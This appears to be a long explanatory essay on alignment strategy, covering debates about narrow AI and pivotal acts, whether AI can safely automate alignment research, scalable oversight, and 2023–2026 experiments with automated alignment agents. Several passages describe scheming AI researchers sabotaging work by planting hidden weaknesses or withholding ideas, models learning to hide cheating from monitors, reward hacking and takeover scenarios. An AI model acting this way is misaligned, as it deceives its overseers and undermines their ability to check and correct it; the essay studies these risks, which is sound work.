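| Checkable narrow tools | Proofs and other useful results, and perhaps more time for research. Nobody has shown how they would stop a rival. | Skill in one domain, perhaps from many shallow patterns and a lot of search. | People, or a simple proof-checking program. |
| Drexler's AI services | Research and engineering across many fields, possibly including defences against dangerous AI. | A great deal in total, divided among systems with limited jobs. | People, with help from other AI systems. The combined result is harder to check than each part. |
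| AI that speeds up brain emulation or human enhancement | Fast copies of trusted people who watch over AI projects, or more intelligent people to work on alignment. | Neuroscience or biology beyond what people can do now. Critics doubt that a limited AI could do the neuroscience for emulation. | Researchers, partly through tests on tissue and animals. These would not show that a copied or altered person still had the same values. |
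| Nanosystem design | Enough physical power to stop every rival, if the machines are feasible. | Engineering well beyond the human level. | Nobody, from the design alone. Tests of the parts would help. |

### How narrow can a strong AI be?

The table lists each candidate as if developers could build an AI that does only the thinking that candidate needs. Yudkowsky doubted that they could. He compared the problem to building a car that can drive itself only if it is painted red. Driving a blue car takes nearly all the same skills, so a system trained on red cars learns to drive both. He expected skill at very hard engineering to be similarly close to skill at planning in general, including plans that involve deceiving people.

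Ngo thought developers could keep scientific skill and power-seeking further apart than evolution did. People evolved to survive and compete in a harsh environment, he argued, but training on mathematics or science would do much less to teach an AI to seek power. He imagined a system that is excellent at experiments lasting a few hours or days but loses track of its task if it runs for a month. Yudkowsky agreed that developers should limit how much a system can keep in view, but a limit set in training may not hold afterwards. He pointed to Transformer-XL, a language model that, as he remembered it, trained on passages of about 380 tokens (short pieces of text) and then coped with about 4,000.

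Yudkowsky gave several reasons why science is more dangerous than proving theorems. A program can check a formal proof, but scientific results usually have to persuade people. A scientist also has to form theories about the real world, and often has to design experiments, which means planning actions for their effects. He agreed that an AI would be safer if it only studied data from a particle collider it had neither built nor run, because it would lack that last ability. But he knew of no pivotal act that such an AI could perform.

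Ngo also suggested an AI that writes plans without carrying them out. Yudkowsky thought this would help only a little, because the dangerous part is the search for plans that work in a complicated world. A system that can do this for an imaginary situation can also do it for the real one if somebody gives it the real one as input. If people then follow a plan they don't fully understand, its harmful effects still happen.

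Yudkowsky still thought a strong narrow AI might be possible. Asked whether an AI could design nanosystems without also being superhuman at manipulating people, he answered "Perhaps, but not by default". He counted a nanosystem designer that never learns enough to notice people among the more plausible miracles that anyone could name in advance. But he objected that nobody knew how to build one, and that more dangerous systems that were easier to build would come first.

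### Specialised systems up to 2026

AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, is the best evidence for narrow AI. It has no general intelligence, yet it predicts the folded shapes of proteins, a problem that biologists had worked on for decades. Researchers can check its predictions against shapes they measure in the laboratory. In 2008 Yudkowsky said that a superintelligence would be able to solve the problem, but he later admitted that he could not have predicted that a system with so little generality would solve it by 2021.

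He told Ngo that if designing nanosystems were the same kind of problem as protein folding, people could perhaps do it safely with an "AlphaFold 3". DeepMind released a system of that name in 2024. It predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and other molecules, but it does not design factories that build other machines. So AlphaFold shows that a narrow system can be superhuman at a hard scientific task and still be safe and checkable, but not that such a system could stop a rival from building AGI.

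In mathematics, general AI systems overtook a specialised one. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. Together with a geometry system, it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof was close to the safe mathematician Yudkowsky had imagined. A year later, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard with proofs in ordinary English, and by 2026 general models led in mathematics and programming.

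This fits Yudkowsky's expectation that developers will choose general systems as the easier way to get high ability. It also counts against relying on the short attention span that Ngo described, because companies have deliberately trained their models to work on longer tasks. It does not show that a strong narrow system is impossible, since customers have mostly paid for general ones. If developers want narrowness as a safeguard, they will probably have to give up some ability or spend more.

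### Critch's objection to acting alone

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher who had worked at MIRI, thought the plan could do harm long before any AI was ready to carry it out. In 2022 he argued that a company intending to shut down all its competitors by force will struggle to work with anyone else. Its rivals will fear that it is about to do something drastic and destroy the world by mistake, so they will hurry to build AGI first. The company will also have to hire people who are willing to violate other people's property and national borders. Its chief executive might then worry that one of them would take a copy of the AGI and use it against the company.

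Critch also found a gap in the reasoning. Even if AGI is extremely powerful and the world must not let careless groups build it, the first group to build AGI doesn't have to use it to stop them. That group will probably develop other surprising capabilities earlier, and it can show these to influential outsiders who had not believed they were possible. The outsiders could then help bring in regulation. Critch agreed that humanity should have a way to shut down runaway AI in an emergency, but he did not want AI companies to plan it.

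Critch's alternative, set out in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, was a "pivotal process", in which many institutions each bring about part of the change. He denied that a single actor has to make it. His example was an "AI immune system", made up of a far more secure internet and equipment that could switch off computers running rogue AI. Building this system would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on everybody, but a pivotal process if several states and companies agreed to build different parts in their own territories. Critch claimed that a pivotal process was safer and more practical to attempt, but did not claim that it would succeed.

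Yudkowsky replied that the example sounded gentle only because it was vague. He asked who would run the equipment, how they would monitor every computer, and what they would do to countries that refused. He thought "burn all GPUs" was at least openly frightening. These are fair questions for Critch, but they also apply to Yudkowsky's own preferred act, which nobody can examine because he has not described it.

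Wentworth compared the plan to regulate AI with gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Governments had not banned that research, even though everybody understands the danger of a plague and the research has far less money behind it than AI. He thought one group acting alone was orders of magnitude more likely to succeed than an agreement between the major governments, even allowing for the hostility the group would provoke. About a year later he conceded that the world had moved slightly closer to governments stopping work on AI capabilities, and that he should lose some credit for his forecast.

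Another reader thought that the company's original intention hardly mattered, because an aligned AGI would advise it whether to act alone. This doesn't help if the AI is narrow. An AI that only designs proteins can't predict how foreign governments will react or undo the mistrust that built up while the company was developing it.

Bensinger was willing to discuss pivotal processes. He thought that if the world is saved, there is about a 2–5% chance that a pivotal process will be what saves it. He mainly objected to making pivotal acts shameful to discuss, because if humanity turns out to need one, people who have never felt free to talk about it will have to plan it in a rush.

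### Does anything have to be pivotal?

Christiano went further than Critch and rejected the search for pivotal acts altogether in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He thought it leads to unrealistic stories about the future and about what AI companies should do. He argued that a company powerful enough to take away everyone's computers could also dictate any other terms, so governments would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. He thought ordinary political influence had a better chance than Yudkowsky allowed. He also thought Yudkowsky was probably wrong about checking, since in most research verifying a good idea is much easier than coming up with one.

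Christiano instead hoped that many modest uses of AI would help, such as fixing weak computer security so that a dangerous system would later have less to exploit. He was already optimistic in 2019, when he said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* that there were several "saving throws", a role-playing game term for chances to escape harm. Even if one thing went badly, something else might still prevent a catastrophe.

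Suppose, for illustration, that unaligned AI has a 20% chance of destroying the world each year, and that ten modest measures each remove a tenth of whatever risk is left. The yearly risk falls to about 7%. Over ten years, the chance of disaster drops from 89% to 52%, a huge improvement. But if the yearly risk then stays at 7%, the chance of disaster within fifty years is still about 97%. Modest measures are enough only if they keep pushing the risk down, or if they give people time to find something that ends the danger.

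Yudkowsky thought that each new developer would bring back the whole danger, however responsibly the earlier ones had behaved. In the debate under *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a critic argued that the search for a pivotal act replaces a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder to solve, and challenged readers to name any pivotal act from the past three billion years. A later contributor found the counter-arguments weak and saw no smooth path from 2022 to a good future without major deliberate actions.

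Whether the modest measures are enough depends largely on how far the leading developer gets ahead. They may come too late if it reaches overwhelming power before anyone else has a comparable system. If several developers advance together, the measures have more time to take effect, and it is harder for any one developer to stop the rest. MIRI's view on this was less definite than some critics remember. In the discussion of *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, one participant pointed out that Yudkowsky's 2008 paper on AI risk expressly left open how fast AI would advance, while stressing that people must be able to handle the fastest plausible case.

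*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* takes a position between the two and replaces "pivotal act" with "AI defense system". The new term leaves open whether the defence would be one dramatic act or a lasting arrangement that many people run. It also drops the GPU example's assumption that the AI must be a corrigible system carrying out a limited order. An AI that has learned human values might provide the defence instead. But the defence still needs an aligned AI capable enough to protect people from an unaligned one, so the new term does not make narrow tools sufficient.

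## Why did MIRI doubt that AI could do the alignment research?

If people won't be safe until they have an aligned and very capable AI, a weaker AI might work out how to build it. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed this in March 2022. He called it a "minimal viable product" for alignment, after the business term for the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. Developers would build an AI just capable enough to do alignment research, check its work, and use the results to align a more capable successor, which would then do better research. Like MIRI's minimal aligned AGI, this would be the least capable system that could do its job, but it would only have to produce research, not stop anyone from building anything.

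### An AI that only has to do research

Leike thought the AI would not need to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many things at once. His team had more ideas than its people could test, and automation would let a company turn computing power into research. People could also ask a model for a hundred or a million ideas and keep the best one, if they could recognise it.

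Leike made the fuller case that December, in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He argued that an AI that did alignment research could work without an internet connection, memory between tasks, or long-term goals, and could know little about biology or human society. It would not compete with commercial products, so its developers could afford to run it safely, even if that was expensive. Leike thought it would need more scrutiny than other systems in one respect, because its research would shape the next generation of AI and it could use this influence to gain power over people.

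The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), argued that having AI do alignment research is at least as feasible as having people do all of it. If people could work out unaided how to build an aligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, they could also build an aligned AI researcher, because the superintelligence would be one and a weaker system should be no harder to align. They might be able to align the weaker system even if they couldn't align a superintelligence. Carlsmith required the AI's research to be as good as that of the top human experts, and he assumed that people might still have to supervise it. Neither approach may work, which is roughly what Yudkowsky and Soares believe. In that case, Carlsmith thought, humanity would have to give up superintelligence or enhance its human researchers before building it.

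OpenAI made the idea its official plan in July 2023. Leike explained in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that a new Superalignment team would build a trustworthy human-level alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem within four years. He would lead the team with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and the company promised them 20% of the computing power it had secured. *OpenAI launches superalignment taskforce*, a commentary on the announcement, welcomed the resources but questioned how the plan made the hard parts of the problem easier. Leike told 80,000 Hours that the approach was "pretty likely going to work".

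The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to new products. He then joined Anthropic to do similar work. The team never had time to test its central idea, so its breakup is better evidence about OpenAI's commitment than about whether the idea is sound.

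*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a later version of the idea of having AI do alignment research. In this version, developers build AI agents that write code, run experiments, design evaluations and probe other models for weaknesses. The developers also confirm that the agents are not scheming, which means strategically pursuing a hidden goal. An agent that sometimes cheats to get a better score would not count as a schemer.

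MIRI's leaders have made four main objections to having AI do alignment research. They think an AI able to do useful alignment research would already be dangerous. They also think people can't reliably tell good alignment ideas from bad ones, and that a capable AI would make errors that people find convincing. Finally, they expect the same AI to speed up the development of more powerful AI at least as much as it speeds up alignment, which could make the plan fail even if the alignment research was excellent.

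### Does useful research need a dangerous AI?

On the first point, a commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a repost of Leike's proposal, wrote that Yudkowsky had consistently maintained that any AI smart enough to help with alignment would also be smart enough that it would inevitably be trying to kill people. The commenter thought Yudkowsky had never really explained why. Yudkowsky and Soares kept to this position in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that an AI able to solve alignment for people would be too capable to trust until somebody had solved it.

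Leike reported hearing from researchers close to MIRI that good alignment research requires the same general planning skill that Yudkowsky thought made AI scientists dangerous. They reasoned that an AI without this skill would miss important facts about how powerful systems behave and how they might seek power. Alignment research also involves human psychology, game theory and computer security, which would help an AI escape control. One critic of OpenAI's plan argued that a system able to handle human values, advanced engineering and hostile opponents would be very close to an AGI, so there would be little time between the first useful assistant and a superhuman one.

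Leike answered that a much weaker system could clearly help with "our kind of alignment research", and that his team would be able to show this. His safest example was a theorem prover much like the one Yudkowsky had imagined, which would speed up any alignment work that relies on formal mathematics.

Carlsmith objected that even if alignment research as a whole aims at a distant result, each AI could do a limited task with a short-term target. An AI that studies the inside of another network may not need to know much about its own situation. He also pointed out that if all AIs capable of serious science are schemers, as some people have told him, then people will only ever do very limited science with AIs that don't scheme. He was less hopeful about keeping dangerous subjects away from an AI that does research, since developers train nearly all leading models on internet text that already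 covers those subjects.

The two sides are partly talking about different research. Leike meant mostly experiments on language models. In his September 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky called most of the field's output "fake or pointless or predictable", so a harmless AI that produced more of it would not impress him. A successful demonstration of the kind Leike wanted would refute the claim that only dangerous AIs can do research in the field, but it would not show that a safe AI can do the research MIRI considers necessary.

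### Can people recognise good research?

Leike's plan relies on a principle he called "evaluation is easier than generation". Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play, and customers can compare phones they couldn't build. Computer scientists know many problems where checking an answer takes far less work than finding one. Christiano made the same claim about research in general.

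Leike's most relevant evidence came from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Writing a paper for it usually takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviewers might spend about twelve hours in total judging it. When the organisers gave the same papers to two separate committees, the committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept them. But the conference accepts about a quarter of its submissions, and even two committees that each picked a quarter at random would agree 62.5% of the time. The reviewers did better than chance, but their agreement doesn't show that they were right.

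Other fields may also be a poor guide, since researchers there often choose problems because they are tractable or just out of reach, as Christiano accepted in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. People work on alignment because it is important, and nobody has made sure that it can be solved.

Yudkowsky argued from the field's history. In a remark that Carlsmith quotes, he said that effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do good on the basis of evidence, had spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Christiano. They still could not work out who was right, even though both men were human and, he claimed, honest. He saw little hope that the same people could check the work of alien minds that might be lying to them. Leike conceded much of this about theory, writing that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any given conceptual work is real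 progress.

John Wentworth, whose research on natural abstractions Soares had praised, argued that buyers who lack expertise can't reliably outsource work because they can't tell a good supplier from a bad one. One of his examples was the single-hose portable air conditioner, which blows air out of the room and so draws warm air in through gaps around the doors and windows. The owner feels a cold breeze, doesn't notice the leak, and is satisfied. Wentworth thought large organisations have similar trouble when managers can't judge the people they hire. On this view, a company that doesn't understand alignment can't fix the problem by hiring a million AI researchers.

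In many markets, buyers who can't judge a product themselves rely on testing laboratories, safety standards and the experience of earlier customers, but each of these requires somebody who can measure whether the product works. Leike gave the example of nutritional supplements, which often lack the ingredients on the label because customers would need a laboratory to find out. The dispute with Wentworth is therefore about how much of alignment people can measure.

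Leike had a good reply to the claim that people can't judge alignment research at all. If they can't, a human who solves the problem won't be able to convince anyone else either, and every developer will have to solve it independently. That would be a problem for MIRI's hopes as well as his. In the debate under *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one critic answered that people judge a colleague's work partly by trusting the colleague. A human's proposal may contain honest mistakes, but it is unlikely to come from a process that selects for proposals that look safe but aren't.

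The participants disagreed about whether recognising a good cipher is easier than inventing one. One thought it obviously was. Another replied that researchers had spent decades learning which attacks to look for before they could judge AES, the standard cipher, and guessed that designing it had taken perhaps a tenth of that effort. Even now nobody can prove AES secure. If alignment is similar, most of the work will go into learning how to judge proposals, and people will need to do a lot of it before they can safely hand the rest over to AI.

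### Errors that persuade people

An AI trained on its reviewers' approval learns to produce whatever gets approval, which may not be good research. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people or machines start to optimise for it. The same critic thought that this was the main problem with automated alignment research, and that checking a proposal is no easier than inventing one when its author is optimising to pass the check.

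Someone else in the debate illustrated the worry with invented numbers, in which 2^200 short documents look like promising alignment proposals to a reviewer and 2^100 of them would produce an aligned AI. If the AI picked one of these documents at random, the proposal would have less than a one in 10^30 chance of working. More careful review would help. Another participant guessed that 2^300 proposals might pass a quick check during training, 2^250 might convince Christiano after a day, and 2^150 might still convince him after five years. If 2^100 of those last proposals were good, there would still be about a thousand trillion bad ones for each good one.

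This argument proves too much, because it applies equally to proposals written by people. A defender of Leike's plan replied that it would make nearly all human alignment research persuasive but wrong, however skilled the reviewers. Neither people nor AIs choose at random from everything that looks convincing. The defender thought that under a long review with informed critics, doing good work soon becomes easier than faking it. The critic answered that people can examine the thinking behind their own proposals, whereas an AI may think so differently from people that it could fake reasoning they can read more easily than it could actually reason that way.

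Developers could also train an AI to imitate existing alignment researchers instead of rewarding it for approval. Another participant thought this would remove the incentive to fool reviewers and still speed up research considerably. But the AI would inherit the faults of the work it copied. It might also acquire goals of its own in training, which Soares feared could happen with any sufficiently capable system.

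### Using AI to check AI

Scalable oversight means using AI to help humans judge work that they could not judge unaided. In a debate, for example, two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Leike favoured recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people evaluate a system's work. Developers use those evaluations to train a better system, which then helps people with harder evaluations. He was encouraged by an experiment in which AI criticism helped people find 50% more flaws in text.

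Yudkowsky had criticized a related idea in 2018, Christiano's plan for "capability amplification". In this plan, a person splits a hard question into pieces and gives them to many copies of an AI assistant. Developers train a new AI to imitate the answers of the whole group, then use copies of the new AI as the assistants. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky wrote that he could not find any concrete version in which all the parts worked at once. One difficulty was that training can check whether an AI gives the right answers, but not whether it is also doing something harmful. Christiano replied that the difficulties were legitimate and that he largely agreed with Yudkowsky's description of them.

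Yudkowsky was no less doubtful in 2021. When a participant in his September discussion suggested scalable oversight, he said he had seen no plausible account of how thoughts that people can follow would add up to powerful results that they can't follow but can still trust. He didn't think that giving the people AI support solved this problem.

Some questions seem to favour the dishonest side in a debate. Anyone can claim that a very large number is prime, but an opponent may have to find a divisor to refute it, which can be extremely hard. Leike thought this case was manageable, since people can learn how statistical tests for primes work and accept the result as evidence. A worse case is an AI that predicts a drug's effects very well but can't explain its predictions. Human trials would not reveal side effects that appear many years later.

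Leike's rule was to discard any work that the AI could not support with evidence, even if the AI was right. He thought an alignment project could tolerate losing some good work this way. The rule protects people from errors in work they know they can't assess, but they could still accept work whose errors they fail to notice. The rule might also discard the ideas that MIRI thinks are needed, if those are the hardest to support.

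Carlsmith doubted that these methods could always make up for a lack of expertise. A large team of ordinary online workers probably couldn't judge new research in string theory, a difficult branch of physics, even if AIs divided it into small tasks and debated it for them. But he thought alignment experts would have a substantially easier task, because they would be judging work at about their own level, at least at first.

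He also wanted developers to study the AI itself as well as its work. If people can grade easy and medium physics problems but not hard ones, they can train an AI on the easy problems and see whether it does honest work on the medium ones. Success would be some evidence that it would do honest work on the hard ones too. Interpretability could provide more evidence if it let developers see what the AI was trying to do.

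### What can a reviewer check?

Suppose an AI researcher reports a training method that reduces how often a coding model cheats on its tests from 30% to 3%. A reviewer can run the code again, add tests the model has never seen, and read a few hundred of its answers to check the count. Another team can try the method on a different model. The reviewer may still misinterpret the result, because the model might cheat as often as before but have learned to hide it, as Bowen Baker and colleagues found in 2025 when they trained a model not to reveal bad intentions in its written reasoning. The reviewer can test for this too, for example by planting opportunities to cheat that leave a hidden trace.

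Now suppose the same AI argues that a superintelligence trained with this method will still accept correction when it could take over the world. A reviewer can ask what "accept correction" means, look for gaps in the logic, and check any claims about present models. Nobody can safely run the decisive test, because it would require giving a superintelligence a real chance to take over. Experiments on weaker systems help only if those systems resemble the superintelligence in the relevant respects. If Soares is right about the sharp left turn, they don't, and nobody can safely run a decisive test of whether he is right either.

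Carlsmith built his analysis on this difference. He called research "conceptual" when people can check it only by thinking and arguing about it, as in most philosophy and long-range forecasting. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it would not count because astronomers could test its predictions. Carlsmith thought humanity had a good record of judging experiments and mathematics but a rather weak one of judging conceptual work.

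He was therefore optimistic about automating the experimental part of alignment. Researchers can inspect and alter every part of a neural network, and they can repeat experiments at the speed of a computer, which biologists can't do with animals. He was cautiously optimistic that people could build a trustworthy AI researcher mostly through experiments, and that it could then help with the conceptual part. He compared this to building an AI that can do physics, which might not require people to do much physics themselves.

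A large supply of automated experiments could also improve the methods for checking conceptual work. Developers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reproduce them. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people find them. They could ask an AI to forecast events that happened after its training data ends. These are good tests, but they measure judgement in areas where somebody already knows the answer, or at least has a good idea of it. Their relevance to claims about superintelligence depends on whether that judgement transfers.

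Yudkowsky and Soares think that people need deep theoretical understanding to align a superintelligence, and their 2025 book compares the field today to alchemy. Carlsmith agreed that people, or the AIs they rely on, would eventually need much better theory. But he argued that engineers learned to build rockets and nuclear reactors while relying little on theory they could not test. MIRI would reply that engineers could survive a rocket explosion and try again.

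### If the AI researcher is scheming

All of this becomes harder if the AI tries to sabotage the research. Leike gave the example of a malicious AI that plants a hidden weakness in another model by controlling the random numbers used in its training. A reviewer who had never heard of this trick would see nothing wrong with the code. Running suspicious code to find out what it does may be dangerous, so it might be easier for a person to rewrite the program from scratch.

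Carlsmith noted that science's good record comes from fields where few people were trying to sabotage the results. A scheming AI could also hold back its best ideas, and reviewers couldn't detect this by checking the ideas it did hand over. He thought the first AIs able to do top-level alignment research might not scheme, especially if they arrived soon and resembled the models of 2025, which he considered quite unlikely to be scheming. If they did scheme, developers might detect and prevent it. As a last resort, developers could accept only work they could check very thoroughly, while blocking the AI's other chances to do harm. He found this option frightening and wanted it to be temporary.

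The number of AIs also matters. A critic of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggested that humanity could rely on a large collective of human-level AIs and agree not to build a single superintelligence. He called this plan deeply irresponsible, but didn't think anyone should be more than 90% sure it would fail for technical reasons. A commenter expected Yudkowsky and Soares to object that one well-behaved AI is very different from a civilisation of them, and that the civilisation might build a dangerous superintelligence, just as people seem likely to do. An automated research programme would face the same problem if it ran thousands of copies with little supervision.

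### The same AI speeds up AI development

Leike admitted in his first proposal that a system similar in design to the AI researcher he proposed might accelerate AI in general more than it accelerated alignment. His team spent most of its time on ordinary machine learning work, such as writing code, training models and looking at graphs. An AI that could do this work could also do it for people making models more powerful.

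He replied that companies would automate machine learning research as soon as they could anyway. A company worried about safety could then move computing power from that research to alignment, which is easier than persuading people to stop work that excites them. Alignment researchers could also concentrate on the tasks that help alignment most, such as choosing better projects, though this was the work he least wanted to entrust to an AI he wasn't sure of.

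A critic of OpenAI's plan pointed out that the first reply gives a reason to use AI researchers once they exist, but no reason to expect alignment to finish first. For alignment to finish first, it would have to add little to the time and resources needed to build AGI, or OpenAI would need a long lead and the discipline to use it. The critic also cited Soares's argument that some necessary parts of alignment research may take a long time no matter how many researchers work on them.

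Suppose, for illustration, that people working unaided would need thirty years to solve alignment and ten to build a superintelligence. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster, they take three years and one year. Superintelligence still comes first, but developers have to wait two years for alignment instead of twenty. If AI makes alignment research only three times faster because the results are hard to check, alignment takes ten years and developers have to wait nine. Automation can therefore help a great deal even if it speeds up both kinds of research equally, but only if somebody is able and willing to wait.

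Alignment research may gain less from automation than capabilities research. A comment under *Can we safely automate alignment research* pointed out that developers can ultimately measure progress in capabilities by revenue or by the production of chips and electricity, but must rely on fallible human judgement for alignment. They can also recover from most failures in capabilities research and try again. The commenter concluded that capabilities research might be easier to automate, however hard people worked on alignment. Carlsmith shared much of this concern, but took some comfort that cheating and flattery by AI models also slow commercial research, which gives companies strong reasons to reduce them.

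The Superalignment team's history counts against Leike's hope that companies will move computing power to alignment when they need to. OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fixed share of its computing power, but by Leike's account the team still ran short while the company was competing to release products. Carlsmith wanted developers to slow down even if they had an AI they could trust to do the research, and he called it extremely dangerous to rush the research while AI was rapidly improving itself. Yudkowsky expected the leading developer to have two years at most before somebody else caught up. In the example, that is just enough time if alignment research speeds up as much as everything else.

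## What has AI contributed to alignment research since 2023?

When Leike proposed his plan in 2022, no AI could carry out a research project, so he and his critics argued using examples from football, air conditioners and conference reviews. Researchers have since tested parts of the dispute. AI agents can now find fixes for many known kinds of bad behaviour in AI models if there is a way to score the result. They have done much worse on research questions that have no such score, which look more like the problem that worries MIRI.

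### A weak teacher and a strong student

In December 2023, OpenAI's Superalignment team published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a set of experiments on how people might train an AI more capable than themselves. The team had no superhuman AI to work with, so it used a small model in place of the human. The researchers trained a model about as capable as GPT-2 on a task, collected its answers, mistakes included, and trained GPT-4 on them. They compared this GPT-4 with another that had learned from the correct answers, and measured how much of the gap the student had made up:

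share of the gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the questions right and GPT-4 gets 90% after learning from correct answers. If GPT-4 gets 75% after learning from the teacher's answers instead, it has recovered half the gap. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half, and nearly 80% when the training also encouraged it to keep its own confident answers when the teacher's differed. It recovered much less at predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer, which was the task closest to alignment.

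This result bears on MIRI's premise that people can't judge the research they would ask for. If a student can do better than its teacher's labels, the AI won't learn some human grading mistakes. But MIRI's leaders could have expected much of this, because it resembles Yudkowsky's example of an AI that gets its arithmetic right despite false training. He and Soares doubt that errors in an AI's goals get corrected in the same way, and the weaker result on human preferences is consistent with that view.

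The team also warned that its set-up might be too easy. GPT-4 had already read many human solutions to similar tasks, and a superhuman AI might be much better at copying human errors than GPT-4 was at copying a small model's. A later theoretical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), traces the main limits to the teacher's quality and the training objective. It also warns that a student trained for too long can overfit to its teacher's mistakes.

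By 2026, AI agents were doing alignment research themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu, Leike and colleagues gave Claude agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments, improved on the results and outperformed human researchers. The team concluded that automating "this kind of research" was already practical, meaning research with a numerical target, since the agents could see after each experiment how well the strong model had done. Anthropic wrote in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) that it wanted to know whether its models could help alignment researchers as much as they already help develop their successors.

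### Ten failures with a score

The largest experiment so far came in August 2026, from a team mostly at Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether agents could correct ten kinds of bad behaviour that researchers already knew how to measure. These were sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief), jailbreaks (complying with a disguised harmful request), deception, power seeking, prompt injection, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the later title is more accurate because the whole study depends on somebody having characterised the failures beforehand.

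The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on small open models with roughly two to seven billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For each failure, four agents surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and the other agents' results, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing how well it worked, so it couldn't invent a justification afterwards. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour, and a separate evaluator scored it.

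The score on each benchmark was the fraction of the gap to perfect behaviour that the new method closed. A model that behaved well in 40% of cases before training and 70% afterwards had closed half the gap. The researchers combined the scores from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, so a model that improved greatly on two benchmarks but not at all on a third scored zero overall. They also disqualified methods that clearly reduced the model's general knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions.

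The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model's behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced nearly all the failures when tested with Petri, which puts a model through simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. But when the agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests, as Goodhart's law would predict. This suggests that using several different measures can give some protection against the problem.

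Most of the methods refined published ones. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on an existing technique. Chen and colleagues required two further agents to convince an AI judge that their methods were novel. The winning method did much better than the usual one in Petri's tests of power seeking but worse in its tests of sycophancy.

This experiment strongly supports Leike's claim that a system far weaker than the ones MIRI feared could help with "our kind of alignment research". It also counts against the broad premise that any AI smart enough to help would be trying to kill people, because Opus 4.8 did useful work and, as far as anyone could tell, didn't try to harm anyone. It doesn't test the narrower premise that an AI would have to be dangerous to work out how to align a superintelligence.

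### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and published on at least one of the ten failures. They averaged 2.5 years of experience. Each person had up to eight hours to develop a method and could use AI to search for papers and help write the proposal, but had to supply the main idea themselves. The team implemented each idea and trained the model with it three times. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

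Neither the researchers nor Anthropic regards this as a direct comparison. The human participants submitted an idea and never learned its score, while the agents saw their scores and tried again, often more than a hundred times. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on the model's general abilities. A person who had seen that result might have fixed the problem with a small change. On the other four failures, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to pass the best human idea, slightly longer than the people had been given.

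The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which makes it look better than it was. If 150 methods were equally good and chance typically moved a score by three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and six human researchers closed 20%. The human figure averages the six proposals, whereas the agents' figure averages the final results of whole searches. Anthropic also reports that Claude's best method on deception did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

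Letting experienced researchers see their scores and revise their methods would be fairer, but it would cost far more. The team paid its human participants $150 an hour, while each agent cost about $4 an hour to run. This difference could make the agents useful even if people with feedback matched them. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

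They also tested whether the agents needed human direction. In 30 runs the agents started from a human idea, and in 30 others they chose their own. The two groups performed about equally well. This is encouraging for Leike's plan to relieve the shortage of researchers, but all the agents had first read the same survey of human research. The experiment shows that they could choose a promising method from the literature, but it didn't test whether they could have managed without it.

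### Can a weaker model train a stronger one?

In Leike's plan, each generation of AI helps to align a more capable one. Chen and colleagues tried this step on a small scale by having Claude Sonnet 5 work on aligning an early version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through some initial training with material relevant to alignment but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but could not change the training method. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and its best one used only about 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65% in Petri's tests of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

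This comparison favours Sonnet 5, which was trying to raise the Petri score. In the main experiment, Petri was an independent test because the agents never optimised for it. Anthropic's usual training also has to deal with much more than these ten failures, so the company's claim that the new procedure is roughly 15,000 times more efficient compares a narrow job with a broad one.

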